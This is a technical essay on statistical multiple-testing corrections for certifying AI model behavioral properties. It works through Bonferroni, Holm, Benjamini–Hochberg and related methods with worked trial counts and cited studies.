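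If the rule is about how the model treats people in danger, only conversations with people in danger count as trials. Counting the other 199 conversations as passes would change the property being certified. A model that mishandled every user in danger would fail in only 0.5% of all conversations, so a certificate that it fails in fewer than 1% of conversations would be true. Pu and colleagues apply the same principle to their grader. An edit can spoil only decisions that were right beforehand, so only those decisions count toward the rate of spoiled decisions, and the size of the whole pool of answers is not enough by itself to establish a certificate.

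Testers therefore write targeted prompts, and a prompt written for one rare situation is usually useless for the others. A realistic list of properties falls between the two extremes. Suppose 60 of the 100 properties apply to nearly every response and the other 40 each need their own prompts. The tester then needs 757 trials shared by the 60 properties and another 757 for each of the 40, or 31,037 in all, almost all of them for the 40.

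### When each property must hold for every group

An average over all users can hide a group that the model serves badly, just as an average over properties can hide a broken rule. A developer who wants to promise the same behavior in every language has to test each language separately, and each combination of property and language is a separate claim.

With 100 properties and 20 languages, there are 2,000 claims, each needing 1,055 clean trials, or about 2.1 million in total. If the developer also wants each claim to hold in five settings, such as a chat window, a coding tool and a phone line, there are 10,000 claims needing 1,215 trials each, or 12.15 million. Adding the languages and settings raises the number of trials per claim by about 60%, from 757 to 1,215, and the total 160-fold. Using the same trials to test several properties still reduces the total within each language and setting,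 but a prompt in Khmer can't also serve as a test in Swahili.

Skipping the Bonferroni correction is risky when there are many groups. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tests a method that lets a language model answer only where its error rate is certifiably low, with a separate certificate for each group of questions. Dropping the correction raised the rate of violated guarantees from 0.6% to 14.0% on a benchmark with 57 subjects, but caused no problems with only five groups. The 57-subject result comes from a setting where the model answered almost no questions, so it is better evidence for the theory than for what would happen in practice.

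Equal samples also don't give every group an equal chance of a certificate. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) studies systems that act on a request only when their confidence is above a cutoff, and tests whether a cutoff can be certified to keep errors at or below 5%. With 500 labeled examples, one system was certified for English in every random split of the data, but for Khmer in only 12% of splits. A tester who runs the same number of trials in each language should expect most of the missing certificates to be for the languages where the model is weakest.

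### Holm's method

Bonferroni divides the 5% error budget by the full length of the list, even though a false certificate is possible only for a property that the model violates. If the model violates 5 properties out of 100, only five terms of the union bound can be nonzero, and the chance of a false certificate is at most 0.25%. A tester who somehow knew the number of violated properties in advance could divide by 5 instead of 100 and would need 459 clean trials per property instead of 757.

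Sture Holm's 1979 method reduces this waste. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $\delta/m$. If it is at or below that limit, the tester certifies the property and compares the next p-value with $\delta/(m-1)$, then the next with $\delta/(m-2)$, and so on. The tester stops at the first p-value above its limit and certifies nothing further.

Here are five properties, tested at a tolerance of 1% with an error budget of 5%.

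| Record | p-value | Holm's limit | Holm | Bonferroni (limit 0.0100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 473 trials, 0 failures | 0.0086 | 0.0100 | Certified | Certified |
| 450 trials, 0 failures | 0.0109 | 0.0125 | Certified | No |
| 620 trials, 1 failure | 0.0143 | 0.0167 | Certified | No |
| 530 trials, 1 failure | 0.0309 | 0.0250 | Stop | No |
| 320 trials, 0 failures | 0.0401 | 0.0500 | No | No |

Holm's method certifies three properties and Bonferroni one. The last p-value is below its own limit, but the tester never gets to it.

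The chance of wrongly certifying any property is still at most 5%. Suppose the model violates $k$ of the $m$ properties, and consider the first one that the tester wrongly certifies. The model meets every property certified before it, and there are at most $m-k$ of those. At least $k$ properties were therefore still on the list, so the limit was at most $\delta/k$. A mistake therefore requires at least one of the $k$ violated properties to have a p-value of $\delta/k$ or less, and by the union bound the probability of that is at most $k \times \delta/k = \delta$. As with Bonferroni, the tests may depend on each other in any way.

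Holm's method certifies everything that Bonferroni certifies, and sometimes more. *StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) used it to choose among 24 configurations of language models, all scored on the same 2,500 prompts. Holm's method certified a tenth claim that Bonferroni missed, and this changed which configuration was selected. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), the last of seven decision rules had a p-value of 0.0397. This was above Bonferroni's limit of 0.0071, but Holm's method accepted the rule because the other six had already passed, which made the full 5% available for the last test.

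For planning a test, the gain is smaller than these cases suggest. If 100 properties all have clean records over the same number of trials, their p-values are identical and the first must still meet $\delta/100$, so the tester needs 757 trials under either method. Holm's method helps when a few properties have slightly worse records than the rest. With 757 trials each, a property with one failure has a p-value of 0.0043, which meets Holm's limit once no more than 11 properties remain. So if 89 properties have clean records and 11 have one failure each, Bonferroni certifies 89 and Holm certifies all 100. But a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% on every property would have only about 47 clean records, and Holm would then certify no more than Bonferroni.

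Holm's method decides whether each property meets its tolerance, but unlike Bonferroni, it doesn't supply a set of upper bounds that the tester can quote together. Bonferroni is therefore the better choice for a tester who wants to publish the bounds. Otherwise there is no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni, since Holm's method requires no extra assumptions or data.

### Šidák's formula

If the tests are independent, the tester can calculate the family-wise error rate exactly instead of bounding it. When the model violates all $m$ properties and each test has an error probability of $a$, the chance of no false certificate is $(1-a)^m$. Setting this equal to $1-\delta$ gives the limit that Zbyněk Šidák proposed in 1967:

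$$a = 1 - (1-\delta)^{1/m}.$$

For 100 properties and a 5% budget, $a$ is 0.0513%, compared with 0.05% under Bonferroni, so each property needs 754 clean trials instead of 757.

The saving is tiny because false certificates are rare. Bonferroni adds up the error probabilities as if no two errors could happen together. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024) calls this an extreme assumption but shows in a footnote that independence leads to almost the same limit, because two rare independent errors hardly ever coincide. The limit can be much looser only if the tests tend to go wrong together.

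Šidák's formula can fail when an error on one property makes an error on another less likely. On one set of shared prompts, for example, a model can't both refuse a request and answer it harmfully, so a sample with few failures of one kind is slightly more likely to contain failures of the other. Even then, by the union bound, the family-wise error rate with Šidák's limit is at most 5.13% when the target is 5%. *Certified Domain Consistency for Multi-Domain Retrieval* (2026) compares the two corrections for a search system that covers several subject areas. Switching from Bonferroni to Šidák lowered one certified bound from 0.709 to 0.693, but the paper reports its certificates with Bonferroni because it is valid under any dependence.

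### Using the correlations between tests

Westfall and Young introduced a method in 1993 that loosens the limit according to how strongly the tests are correlated. Breheny (2025), in the lecture notes *Family-wise error rates*, demonstrates it on data from 72 leukemia patients, testing which of 7,129 genes differ in activity between two types of the disease. The analyst shuffles the diagnoses among the patients but keeps each patient's gene measurements together, which removes any real link between genes and diagnosis while preserving the correlations among genes. After each of many shuffles, the analyst recalculates all 7,129 p-values and records the smallest. In its simplest form, the method sets the limit at the value that the smallest p-value falls below in 5% of shuffles. If many genes rise and fall together, there are fewer separate chances of an extreme result, so the limit is higher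 than Bonferroni's.

At an uncorrected 5% level, 2,071 genes differed. Bonferroni correction left 260 of them and Holm left 262. Westfall–Young, which used the correlations, left 286, or 10% more than Bonferroni.

Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011), in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*, explain how large the gain can get when tests are strongly correlated and so carry only as much information as a smaller number of "effective" tests. In the extreme case where the tests form $B$ blocks and all the tests in a block give the same result, the right limit for each test is close to $\delta/B$. If 100 properties amounted to 10 such blocks, a clean test would take 528 trials per property instead of 757. If all 100 were copies of one property, it would take 299.

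Meinshausen and colleagues also prove that, for a very large number of tests, no method that applies a single cutoff to all the p-values can do better than Westfall–Young. One of their conditions is that very few of the null hypotheses are false. This suits genetics, where most genes have nothing to do with a given disease, but not certification. There, each null hypothesis is that the model violates a property, so nearly all of them are false for a good model.

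There are two more basic obstacles to using the method for certificates. If each property has its own trials, the results are independent, so there is no correlation to exploit. And a comparison with a fixed tolerance has no labels to shuffle. The tester could repeatedly resample the observed results instead, but this works badly when failures are rare. If no trial has failed, the resamples will have no failures either, and the data contain no information about which failures tend to occur together.

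In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used simulated AI evaluations to compare corrections for confidence intervals when several models answer the same questions. A resampling method related to Westfall–Young did no better than Šidák's formula below 100 questions and began to do better at around 200. Another resampling method broke down on pass-or-fail data in which one result was rare, the kind of data that certification produces.

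### Is Bonferroni too conservative?

People often object that Bonferroni is so cautious that it misses real findings. They are right when the hypotheses are near-copies of each other. Angelopoulos and colleagues test many neighboring settings of the same cutoff on the same data, so the results are almost identical, and dividing by the number of settings makes each test stricter than necessary. The same problem arises when a developer pads a list with several wordings of one rule, though merging the duplicates before testing is simpler than any statistical correction.

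The objection is mostly wrong for lists of distinct properties. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and compared them in pairs with six correlated tests. Without correction, at least one test reported a false difference 19.2% of the time. With Bonferroni, the rate was 4.2%, so the correlation left less than one percentage point of the allowed 5% unused. On real data from six models, five of the 15 comparisons were significant before correction, and three remained significant with either Bonferroni or Holm.

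Larger families give similar results. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, made 210 comparisons between language models on one benchmark. The multiplier that sets the width of each confidence interval was 3.675 with Bonferroni, 3.668 with Šidák and 3.513 with a method that used the correlations. The required sample grows with the square of that multiplier, so the last method would match Bonferroni's precision with about 9% fewer questions. That reduction is worthwhile when it requires only computing time. However, these are comparisons between models, where failures are common enough to measure the correlations.

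No correction that keeps the same 5% guarantee can bring a clean test below the 299 trials that a single property needs. On a list of 100 properties, replacing Bonferroni could therefore save at most about 60% of the trials, and only if all the properties were duplicates. Scoring the same trials for all 100 properties, instead of running separate trials for each, saves 99%. A tester who finds the total too high will usually save more by looking for properties that can share prompts than by looking for a better correction.

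## Accepting a small share of false certificates

Bonferroni and Holm both limit the chance of even one false certificate. A tester who promises less than that can get by with fewer trials. Let $V$ be the number of false certificates on a list and $R$ the number of all certificates on it. The *false discovery rate* is the average of the share $V/R$ over many repetitions of the whole test:

$$\text{FDR} = E\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right].$$

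The maximum in the denominator makes the share zero when the tester issues no certificates. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed limiting this rate instead of the family-wise error rate. A "discovery" is any rejected null hypothesis, which here is a certificate.

The share of certificates that are false is zero when no certificate is false and is never more than one, so its average, the false discovery rate, is at most the probability that at least one certificate is false. Bonferroni and Holm therefore limit the false discovery rate too, but a method that limits only this rate can be less strict.

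### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The tester sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and gives the $i$-th a limit of $i\delta/m$. The tester then works down from the largest p-value and stops at the first one at or below its limit. The tester certifies the property with that p-value and every property with a smaller one.

Here are ten properties with a tolerance of 1% and $\delta$ set to 5%.

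| Position | Record | p-value | Limit | Benjamini–Hochberg | Bonferroni (limit 0.0050) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 trials, 0 failures | 0.0009 | 0.0050 | Certified | Certified |
| 2 | 560 trials, 0 failures | 0.0036 | 0.0100 | Certified | Certified |
| 3 | 700 trials, 1 failure | 0.0071 | 0.0150 | Certified | No |
| 4 | 450 trials, 0 failures | 0.0109 | 0.0200 | Certified | No |
| 5 | 600 trials, 1 failure | 0.0170 | 0.0250 | Certified | No |
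| 6 | 530 trials, 1 failure | 0.0309 | 0.0300 | Certified | No |
| 7 | 520 trials, 1 failure | 0.0336 | 0.0350 | Certified | No |
| 8 | 310 trials, 0 failures | 0.0444 | 0.0400 | No | No |
| 9 | 600 trials, 2 failures | 0.0611 | 0.0450 | No | No |
| 10 | 600 trials, 3 failures | 0.1499 | 0.0500 | No | No |

The last three p-values are above their limits. The seventh is below its limit, so the tester stops there and certifies seven properties, compared with two under Bonferroni. The sixth property gets a certificate even though its p-value is slightly above its own limit, because the tester certifies every property whose p-value is no larger than the seventh.

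The limits come from estimating the share of certificates that are false. If the tester certifies every property with a p-value at or below a cutoff $a$, the expected number of false certificates is at most $a \times m$. With ten properties and a cutoff of 0.0336, the estimate is 0.336 false certificates out of seven, or 4.8%. Raising the cutoff to 0.0444 would add an eighth certificate but raise the estimate to 0.444 out of eight, or 5.6%. Benjamini and Hochberg show that their procedure always picks the cutoff that yields the most certificates while keeping this estimated share at or below $\delta$.

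An estimate made after seeing the results is not yet a guarantee, but there is a short proof for independent tests. Take one property that the model violates, and hold the results of all the other tests fixed. If the procedure certifies this property at all, it certifies some fixed number $r$ of properties in total, because lowering a p-value that already passes changes nothing. To be one of the $r$, the violated property needs a p-value of at most $r\delta/m$, and the probability of that is at most $r\delta/m$. The false certificate then makes up $1/r$ of the list. On average, this property therefore adds at most

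$$\frac{r\delta}{m} \times \frac{1}{r} = \frac{\delta}{m}$$

to the false share. If the model violates $m_0$ properties, the false discovery rate is at most $m_0\delta/m$, which is never more than $\delta$.

The saving in trials is largest for a good model. Suppose a tester is testing 100 properties with a tolerance of 1%. Some have clean records, and the rest fail too often to certify.

| Properties with clean records | Limit they must meet | Clean trials for each |
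|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 299 |
| 50 | 2.5% | 368 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 528 |
| 1 | 0.05% | 757 |

Bonferroni requires 757 trials per property in every row. With the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the number depends on the fraction of properties that pass, not on the length of the list, so 1,000 properties with clean records would also need only 299 trials each.

Even a good model can't be expected to pass every trial, so suppose a model has a true failure rate of 0.1% on all 100 properties. With 640 trials per property, or 64,000 in total, the procedure accepts records with up to two failures and certifies about 97 properties. Bonferroni needed 138,800 trials in total to certify about 95. With 640 trials per property, it would certify none, because even a record with no failures has a p-value of 0.0016, which is too high for its threshold.

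### An average over repetitions

At 5%, the procedure ensures that on average at most one in twenty of the issued certificates is false, but it doesn't identify the false ones. The certificates with the largest p-values are usually the most doubtful, but the results can't show whether a particular certificate is correct or the model passed the test by luck.

The false share on a particular list can also be far above 5%. Suppose a model is just above the tolerance on all 100 properties. In about 95% of runs the procedure certifies nothing, and the false share is zero. In the other 5% it certifies at least one property, and every certificate is false. The average share over all runs is still 5%, but it is 100% among the runs that produce a list. Benjamini and Hochberg use this case to explain why a procedure cannot limit the share in every run, or even the average share among the runs that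 produce a list.

A bound on the average share of false certificates also weakly limits how often the share is high. If the average is at most 5%, the share can reach one half in at most 10% of repetitions, because any more would be enough to raise the average above 5%.

Large shares of false certificates are more likely when the tests tend to go wrong together. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (2026) simulates tests that all depend on one shared random factor. The false share is typically modest for ordinary values of the factor, but unusual values can produce much larger shares, which noticeably raise the average.

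### When the tests are not independent

If each property has its own trials, the tests are independent and the proof above applies. Shared trials make them dependent. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, proved that the procedure still works under a form of positive dependence. Let $X_i$ be the test result for a violated property, with higher values meaning better results. Let $D$ be any set of outcomes for the whole list that an outcome cannot leave by improving, such as "at least 50 properties have clean records". The condition is that

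$$P(D \mid X_i = x)$$

never falls as $x$ rises. Roughly, a better result on one violated property must never make good results elsewhere less likely. The condition involves the properties that the model meets as well as the ones it violates, as *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) points out.

The condition is plausible when the same weakness leads a model to break several rules, such as those against inventing citations and inventing quotations. It fails for pairs like refusing a request and answering it harmfully.

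For cases where the tester can't vouch for the condition, Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that dividing $\delta$ by

$$1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1m$$

makes the procedure valid under any dependence. This sum is 2.9 for ten properties, 5.2 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000. With 100 clean records, the correction raises the requirement from 299 trials per property to 462, still well below Bonferroni's 757. But when few properties pass, it can be stricter than Bonferroni. In the table of ten, the limits become 0.0017, 0.0034, 0.0051 and so on, and only the first property gets a certificate. Bonferroni certified two, and it too is valid under any dependence. So the correction is worth using only on a list where the tester expects to certify a fair number of properties, more than five in the case of 100.

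If the tester ignores dependence, the false discovery rate for 100 properties could in theory reach 5.2 times the target, or about 26% for a 5% target. Benjamini and Yekutieli describe the known worst case for a closely related error rate as bizarre and rare in practice, and they report that two negatively correlated normal tests exceed their limit only slightly. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* establishes a failure in a less contrived setting, with correlated normal results and two-sided tests. In one of its simulations, the rate was about 3.5 standard errors above a 1% target, though simulations at some other list lengths found no clear excess. Certificates use one-sided tests, so this example doesn't carry over directly. For a list with shared prompts, I expect ordinary dependence to matter less than which properties are on the list, but there is no general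 proof of that.

### When the p-values are themselves estimates

The guarantee also requires valid p-values. The p-value for a certificate comes from an exact formula, so a small sample makes it larger but still valid. With 100 trials and a tolerance of 1%, even zero failures give a p-value of 0.37.

Other tests estimate the p-value by simulation. A tester comparing two models might shuffle the results between them many times and count how often the shuffled results differ by at least as much as the real ones. Each shuffle is one draw from the null distribution, and with few draws the p-value is coarse. *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces* (Perets and Mannor, 2026) gives an example in which an AI judge compared language models with a fixed baseline on 805 prompts. With six draws per prompt, the smallest valid p-value was 1/7, or about 0.14, so the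 Benjamini–Hochberg procedure could not reject any hypothesis at any usual target. For 1,000 hypotheses and a target of 5%, Perets and Mannor cite a guideline of about 10,000 draws per hypothesis.

In simulations, Perets and Mannor found that running the procedure on estimated p-values could do worse than lose discoveries, because its false discovery rate went well above the 10% target. They had built the test cases from ten real datasets and flipped 20% of the labels at random to imitate corrupted data. They attribute the excess to the combination of estimation error and a wrong model of the data, so the result does not show that few draws alone would push the rate above the target. It is still a good reason to use the exact formula whenever one exists.

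### Certificates and detected violations

Testers use false discovery control both to certify properties and to search for violations, but "discovery" means something different in each case. Certification starts by assuming that the model violates a property, while a search for violations starts by assuming that the model meets it.

| | Certification | Search for violations |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The model meets the property | The model violates the property |
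| False discovery | A broken rule gets a certificate | An acceptable behavior gets flagged |
| Cost of a false discovery | Users rely on a guarantee that is wrong | Engineers investigate a problem that isn't there |
| Missed discovery | A good behavior goes uncertified | A broken rule goes unnoticed |

A 5% false discovery rate in a search for violations means that few of the alarms are false, but it doesn't limit how many violations the search missed. A developer therefore can't treat the unflagged properties as safe. In a single test with 299 trials, a tolerance of 1% and a 5% error limit, a developer can certify the property after zero failures and report a violation after seven or more. With one to six failures, the developer can do neither.

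A third kind of discovery is an improvement. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, trained small language models not to change their answers to suit the user's stated opinion. They made 166 comparisons, most of them between a model before and after training, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to all of them as one family at 5%. Seventy-seven comparisons passed, the largest p-value among them being 0.0228, against a limit of $0.05 \times 77/166$, or 0.0232, at position 77. An average false share of 5% on a list that long would be about four false improvements, and, as the paper notes, the procedure doesn't identify which ones are false.

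The paper argues that positive dependence is plausible because tests within a training run share questions and a starting model, but it doesn't check whether the dependence holds. With the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, the limit at position 77 would fall to about 0.004, and some of the 77 would no longer qualify.

Even a real improvement is not enough to certify a property. In the main experiment, the share of answers that flipped under user pressure fell from 23% to 4% on a 100-question test set. With four flips in 100 questions, the upper bound on the true flip rate is still about 8.9%. One of the 77 surviving results was a reduction in flips by a model that had collapsed into giving the same answer to nearly everything. Its answers stopped flipping, but its accuracy under pressure fell by 25 percentage points. Mytsyk and colleagues marked this result as a collapse, but no choice of error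 rate would have caught it, because the reduction in flips was statistically sound.

### Is it strict enough for safety work?

There is a good case for accepting a small share of false certificates in screening. Benjamini and Hochberg give the example of screening chemicals as possible drugs, where too many false leads would burden the next round of tests but a few do little harm. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) also recommends Benjamini–Hochberg for screening, and Holm for claims that a study sets out to confirm. In one of Benjamini and Hochberg's simulations, with 32 real effects of different sizes, Bonferroni found 42% of the effects and their procedure found 65%.

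False discovery control also works better than family-wise control when a developer runs many separate evaluations. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that controlling the false discovery rate within each of several large families also controls it across all of them, unless some family consists only of true null hypotheses. A developer could therefore test 20 languages separately at 5% and still have an overall false discovery rate of about 5%. With a 5% family-wise limit in each of 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false certificate could be 64%.

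The case for accepting a small share of false certificates is much weaker for a public list of safety guarantees. Benjamini and Hochberg assume that a false discovery does less damage when it is one of many discoveries. That assumption suits a medical researcher forming an overall judgment about a treatment, but not readers who each rely on a single entry, such as a certificate that a model won't help someone make a nerve agent.

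Benjamini and Hochberg reanalyzed a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients, with 15 comparisons of deaths and other events. The Bonferroni correction supported three findings, one about allergic reactions and two about bleeding. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure added a fourth, that one treatment reduced deaths, with a p-value of 0.0095 against a limit of 0.0133. Of the four, this finding was the most important and had the weakest evidence. The procedure limits only the average share of errors among the findings, so it doesn't give a doctor a separate guarantee about the finding on deaths.

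A long list of easy passes makes this worse. Suppose a model barely violates 5 of 100 properties and easily meets the other 95. The 95 easy passes raise the limit for the remaining properties to almost 5%. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of the five violated properties gets a certificate is then about 22%, even though the false discovery rate is at most 0.25%. Holm would keep that chance at or below 5%.

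A developer could exploit this. Suppose a model barely violates one rule on a list of ten dangerous behaviors and badly violates the other nine. The barely violated rule has to meet a limit of 0.5% to get a certificate. If the developer adds 90 trivial properties that the model is sure to pass, the limit rises to 4.55%, and a false certificate for that dangerous behavior becomes about nine times as likely with no new evidence about it. Under Bonferroni, adding 90 properties would make the test of that rule ten times stricter.

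The usual reply is that a tester can apply a family-wise limit to the critical properties and a false discovery limit to the rest. If 5 of 100 properties are critical and no trial fails, the five need 459 trials each with Bonferroni and the other 95 need 299 each. The total is 30,700 trials, compared with 75,700 if the family-wise limit covers all 100. I think this answers most of the objection, as long as the critical properties form their own family, so that easy passes on other properties can't loosen their tests. Splitting the list doesn't help with a behavior that nobody recognized as critical beforehand.

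### What each guarantee costs

All the totals so far give each property a fixed number of trials. Jamieson and Jain (2018), in *A Bandit Approach to Multiple Testing with False Discovery Control*, worked out how the total grows when the tester can choose after every trial which property to test next. Their results use three quantities:

- $m$ is the number of properties. (The paper writes $n$, which already means the number of trials here.)
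- $k$ is the number of properties for which a discovery would be correct. In certification, these are the ones the model meets.
- $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the true pass rate of any of those $k$ properties and the pass rate required for a certificate.

The tester also has to decide whether to find most of the $k$ properties, meaning an expected share of at least $1-\delta$, or to meet the stricter goal of finding all of them with probability at least $1-\delta$. The table shows how the total number of trials grows for a fixed $\delta$ such as 5%, leaving out constant factors and some very slowly growing terms.

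| Goal | False discovery control | Family-wise control |
|---|---|---|
| Find most of the $k$ | $\dfrac{m}{\Delta^2}$ | $\dfrac{(m-k) + k\log(m-k)}{\Delta^2}$ |
| Find all of the $k$ | $\dfrac{(m-k)\log k + k}{\Delta^2}$ | $\dfrac{(m-k)\log k + k\log(m-k)}{\Delta^2}$ |

The factor $\log(m-k)$ comes from allowing no false certificates. Any of the $m-k$ violated properties could be certified by mistake, so each of the $k$ good ones needs stronger evidence to distinguish it from all of them. Switching to false discovery control removes this factor. The factor $\log k$ comes from requiring a certificate for every good property. Even the one with the unluckiest samples must be certified, so the tester has to sample unpromising properties for longer in case one of them is good. If the tester drops both requirements, both factors disappear and the total number of samples grows in proportion to the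 number of properties.

The top-left and bottom-right results are close to the best possible, because they match known lower bounds on the number of trials any method needs. Jamieson and Jain knew of no lower bounds for the other two.

They also proved lower bounds for *uniform sampling*, which gives every property the same number of trials. Uniform sampling needs at least on the order of $m\log(m/k)/\Delta^2$ trials to find most of the $k$ with false discovery control when $k$ is less than half of $m$. It needs at least on the order of $m\log(m)/\Delta^2$ trials to find all of them with family-wise control.

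Adaptive sampling needs fewer trials than uniform sampling even when all $k$ good properties are equally good. Uniform sampling gives every property as many trials as a good one needs to meet a strict limit. The adaptive method always tests the uncertified property whose pass rate could still plausibly be the highest, so the long runs of trials go mainly to promising properties. In simulations with normally distributed results, it found 95% of the good options with at most about a third as many samples as uniform sampling.

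To guarantee a false discovery rate of 5%, the proof requires running the Benjamini–Hochberg step at about 0.12%, because choosing trials based on earlier results can make the p-values dependent. Jamieson and Jain ran their simulations at 5% and recommend doing the same in practice, since they believe the stricter level is mostly a by-product of the proof.

The table is a guide to the logarithms, not to the number of trials needed. The factor $1/\Delta^2$ comes from bounds that, like Hoeffding's, do not account for the low variance of results when failures are rare. For a tolerance of 1% and a true failure rate of 0.1%, $1/\Delta^2$ is about 12,300, but a few hundred trials are enough to certify one such property.

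Adaptive sampling probably gains much less than a factor of three when the model being certified is good. Most properties then deserve a certificate, so $m/k$ is close to one and there is almost no logarithmic factor for adaptive sampling to remove. The gain should be larger in a search for violations, where $k$ is the number of broken rules. If a model breaks 5 rules out of 100, $\log(m/k)$ is about 3, and uniform sampling uses most of its trials on rules that the model follows.

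## Properties added and results selected during testing

The totals so far assume that the tester listed all $m$ claims before testing began. In practice testers rerun tests, compare versions of the model, and think of new properties while reading its outputs. The union bound adds the error probabilities of all the tests that could have led to a certificate, so $m$ must count every one of them, including those the tester never reports.

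### Rerunning a failed test

Suppose a model's failure rate is just above the tolerance, and its developer repeats a failed test with new trials until the model passes. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of getting one within ten attempts is about 40%, the same as when testing ten different properties once each. If the developer reports only the last attempt, readers can't tell this model from one that passed the first time.

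Testers can remedy this by fixing the maximum number of attempts in advance and dividing the error budget among them. With ten attempts at 0.5% each, a test with no failures takes 528 trials instead of 299. A run that stopped because a server crashed doesn't count as an attempt if the crash was unrelated to the model's behavior.

### Choosing the best of several versions

Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, all with a true failure rate of 1%, and tests each one 1,000 times. The average version fails ten times, but if the results are independent, the best of the 20 will typically fail only about five times, so its measured failure rate will be about half its true rate. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

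Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, looked for this effect in 11 open-weight language models. They used two automatic methods to search for prompts that raised the models' scores on math and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, then scored a shortlist of prompts on separate questions. On average, the best prompt scored 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method.

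Only part of that gap is the winner's curse, because the reference value is an average over the shortlist that weights good prompts only slightly more than bad ones. The best prompt's score was 0.7 to 0.9 points above the estimate from a fairer method, which picks the winner on one part of the questions, scores it on the rest, and averages over many such splits. This error is small for a benchmark score, but many tolerances are no larger.

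A developer who needs only one version can choose it with one set of trials and certify it with another. If the developer runs 100 trials on each of the 20 versions to choose a winner, then 299 new trials on the winner, the total is 2,299 trials. The second test needs no correction because it covers only one version. But if the winner fails, testing the runner-up counts as another attempt.

### Learn then Test

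Certifying several versions at once costs more, but it lets the developer choose among those that pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues call their procedure for this "Learn then Test". The candidates can be versions of a model or settings of a single one. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, mention safety filters and temperature, which controls how random a language model's word choices are. They allow any tuning method to propose the candidates. The procedure has four steps:

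1. List the candidates $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_K$ before looking at the test data. For each one, the null hypothesis is that its failure rate $R(\lambda_j)$ is above the tolerance $t$.
2. Compute a valid p-value for each candidate, for example with the binomial formula.
3. Apply a method that limits the family-wise error rate. With Bonferroni, the candidates whose p-values are at most $\delta/K$ survive.
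4. Choose any survivor, for any reason, even by looking at the same data again.

If $\hat\Lambda$ is the set of survivors, then

$$P\big(R(\lambda) \le t \text{ for every } \lambda \in \hat\Lambda\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The developer can safely choose any survivor in the last step because the guarantee of meeting the tolerance covers all the survivors at once. If none survives, the developer has nothing to deploy with a guarantee.

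The table compares five settings of a safety filter, from strict to loose, each tested on the same 1,000 harmful requests. The tolerance is 1% and the Bonferroni limit is 0.01. The last column gives the share of a separate set of harmless requests that the model refused.

| Setting | Failures | p-value | Certified | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.00004 | Yes | 14% |
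| B | 1 | 0.0005 | Yes | 9% |
| C | 2 | 0.0027 | Yes | 6% |
| D | 4 | 0.0287 | No | 4% |
| E | 9 | 0.46 | No | 2% |

A developer who trusted the measured rates would choose E, since nine failures in 1,000 is below 1%. Learn then Test leaves only A, B and C, and the developer can pick C because it refuses the fewest harmless requests of these. The guarantee covers C's failure rate but not its measured refusal rate of 6%, which may underestimate the true rate because the developer used it to choose C.

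When a developer tests 20 versions on 100 properties, the number of claims to correct for depends on what it publishes. If it publishes every certificate that any version qualifies for, the correction must cover 2,000 claims, which requires 1,055 clean trials per property. If it accepts a version only when that version passes on all 100 properties, the version's p-value is the largest of its 100 p-values, so the correction covers only the 20 versions and 597 clean trials per property are enough.

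### Adding a property after seeing the outputs

Suppose a model has 200 bad habits, each of which appears in just over 1% of its responses. In a sample of 299 responses, each habit has about a 5% chance of not appearing, so about ten will be missing. A tester who notices that those ten are missing from the sample and adds their absence to the list of properties will issue ten false certificates. Here $m$ should be 200, but in practice nobody knows how many habits the tester might have noticed.

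The tester should therefore test the new property on fresh trials. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) similarly recommends that scientists in general use one dataset to find hypotheses and another to confirm them before publication. The new property also needs a share of the error budget, which the tester can reserve in advance. If the tester allots 4% to 100 original properties and 1% to up to ten later ones, the original properties need 779 clean trials each instead of 757, and the later ones need 688 each.

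### Reusing a test set

Fresh trials are expensive when experts have to write the prompts, so testers often reuse the same prompts. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how misleading this can be. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip. No method can predict such labels more than 50% of the time. They kept the attributes that seemed to match the label in both sets and built a classifier from the 500 strongest. Its measured accuracy on the same test set was over 63%.

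Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns about the test set. For each question, such as the accuracy of a new classifier, the algorithm compares the answers on the training and test sets. If the two are close, it returns the training answer. Otherwise it returns the test answer with random noise added and deducts one from a budget $B$. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. The test set size needed for $m$ questions grows with $\ln m$, as it does when the analyst fixes the questions in advance. It also grows roughly with the square root of $B$ when $B$ is large.

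The constants in the proof are too large for practical use. For 100 questions, an accuracy of one percentage point, a 5% error budget and $B=1$, the theorem requires about 138 million test examples. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiment, and the algorithm still prevented the false result.

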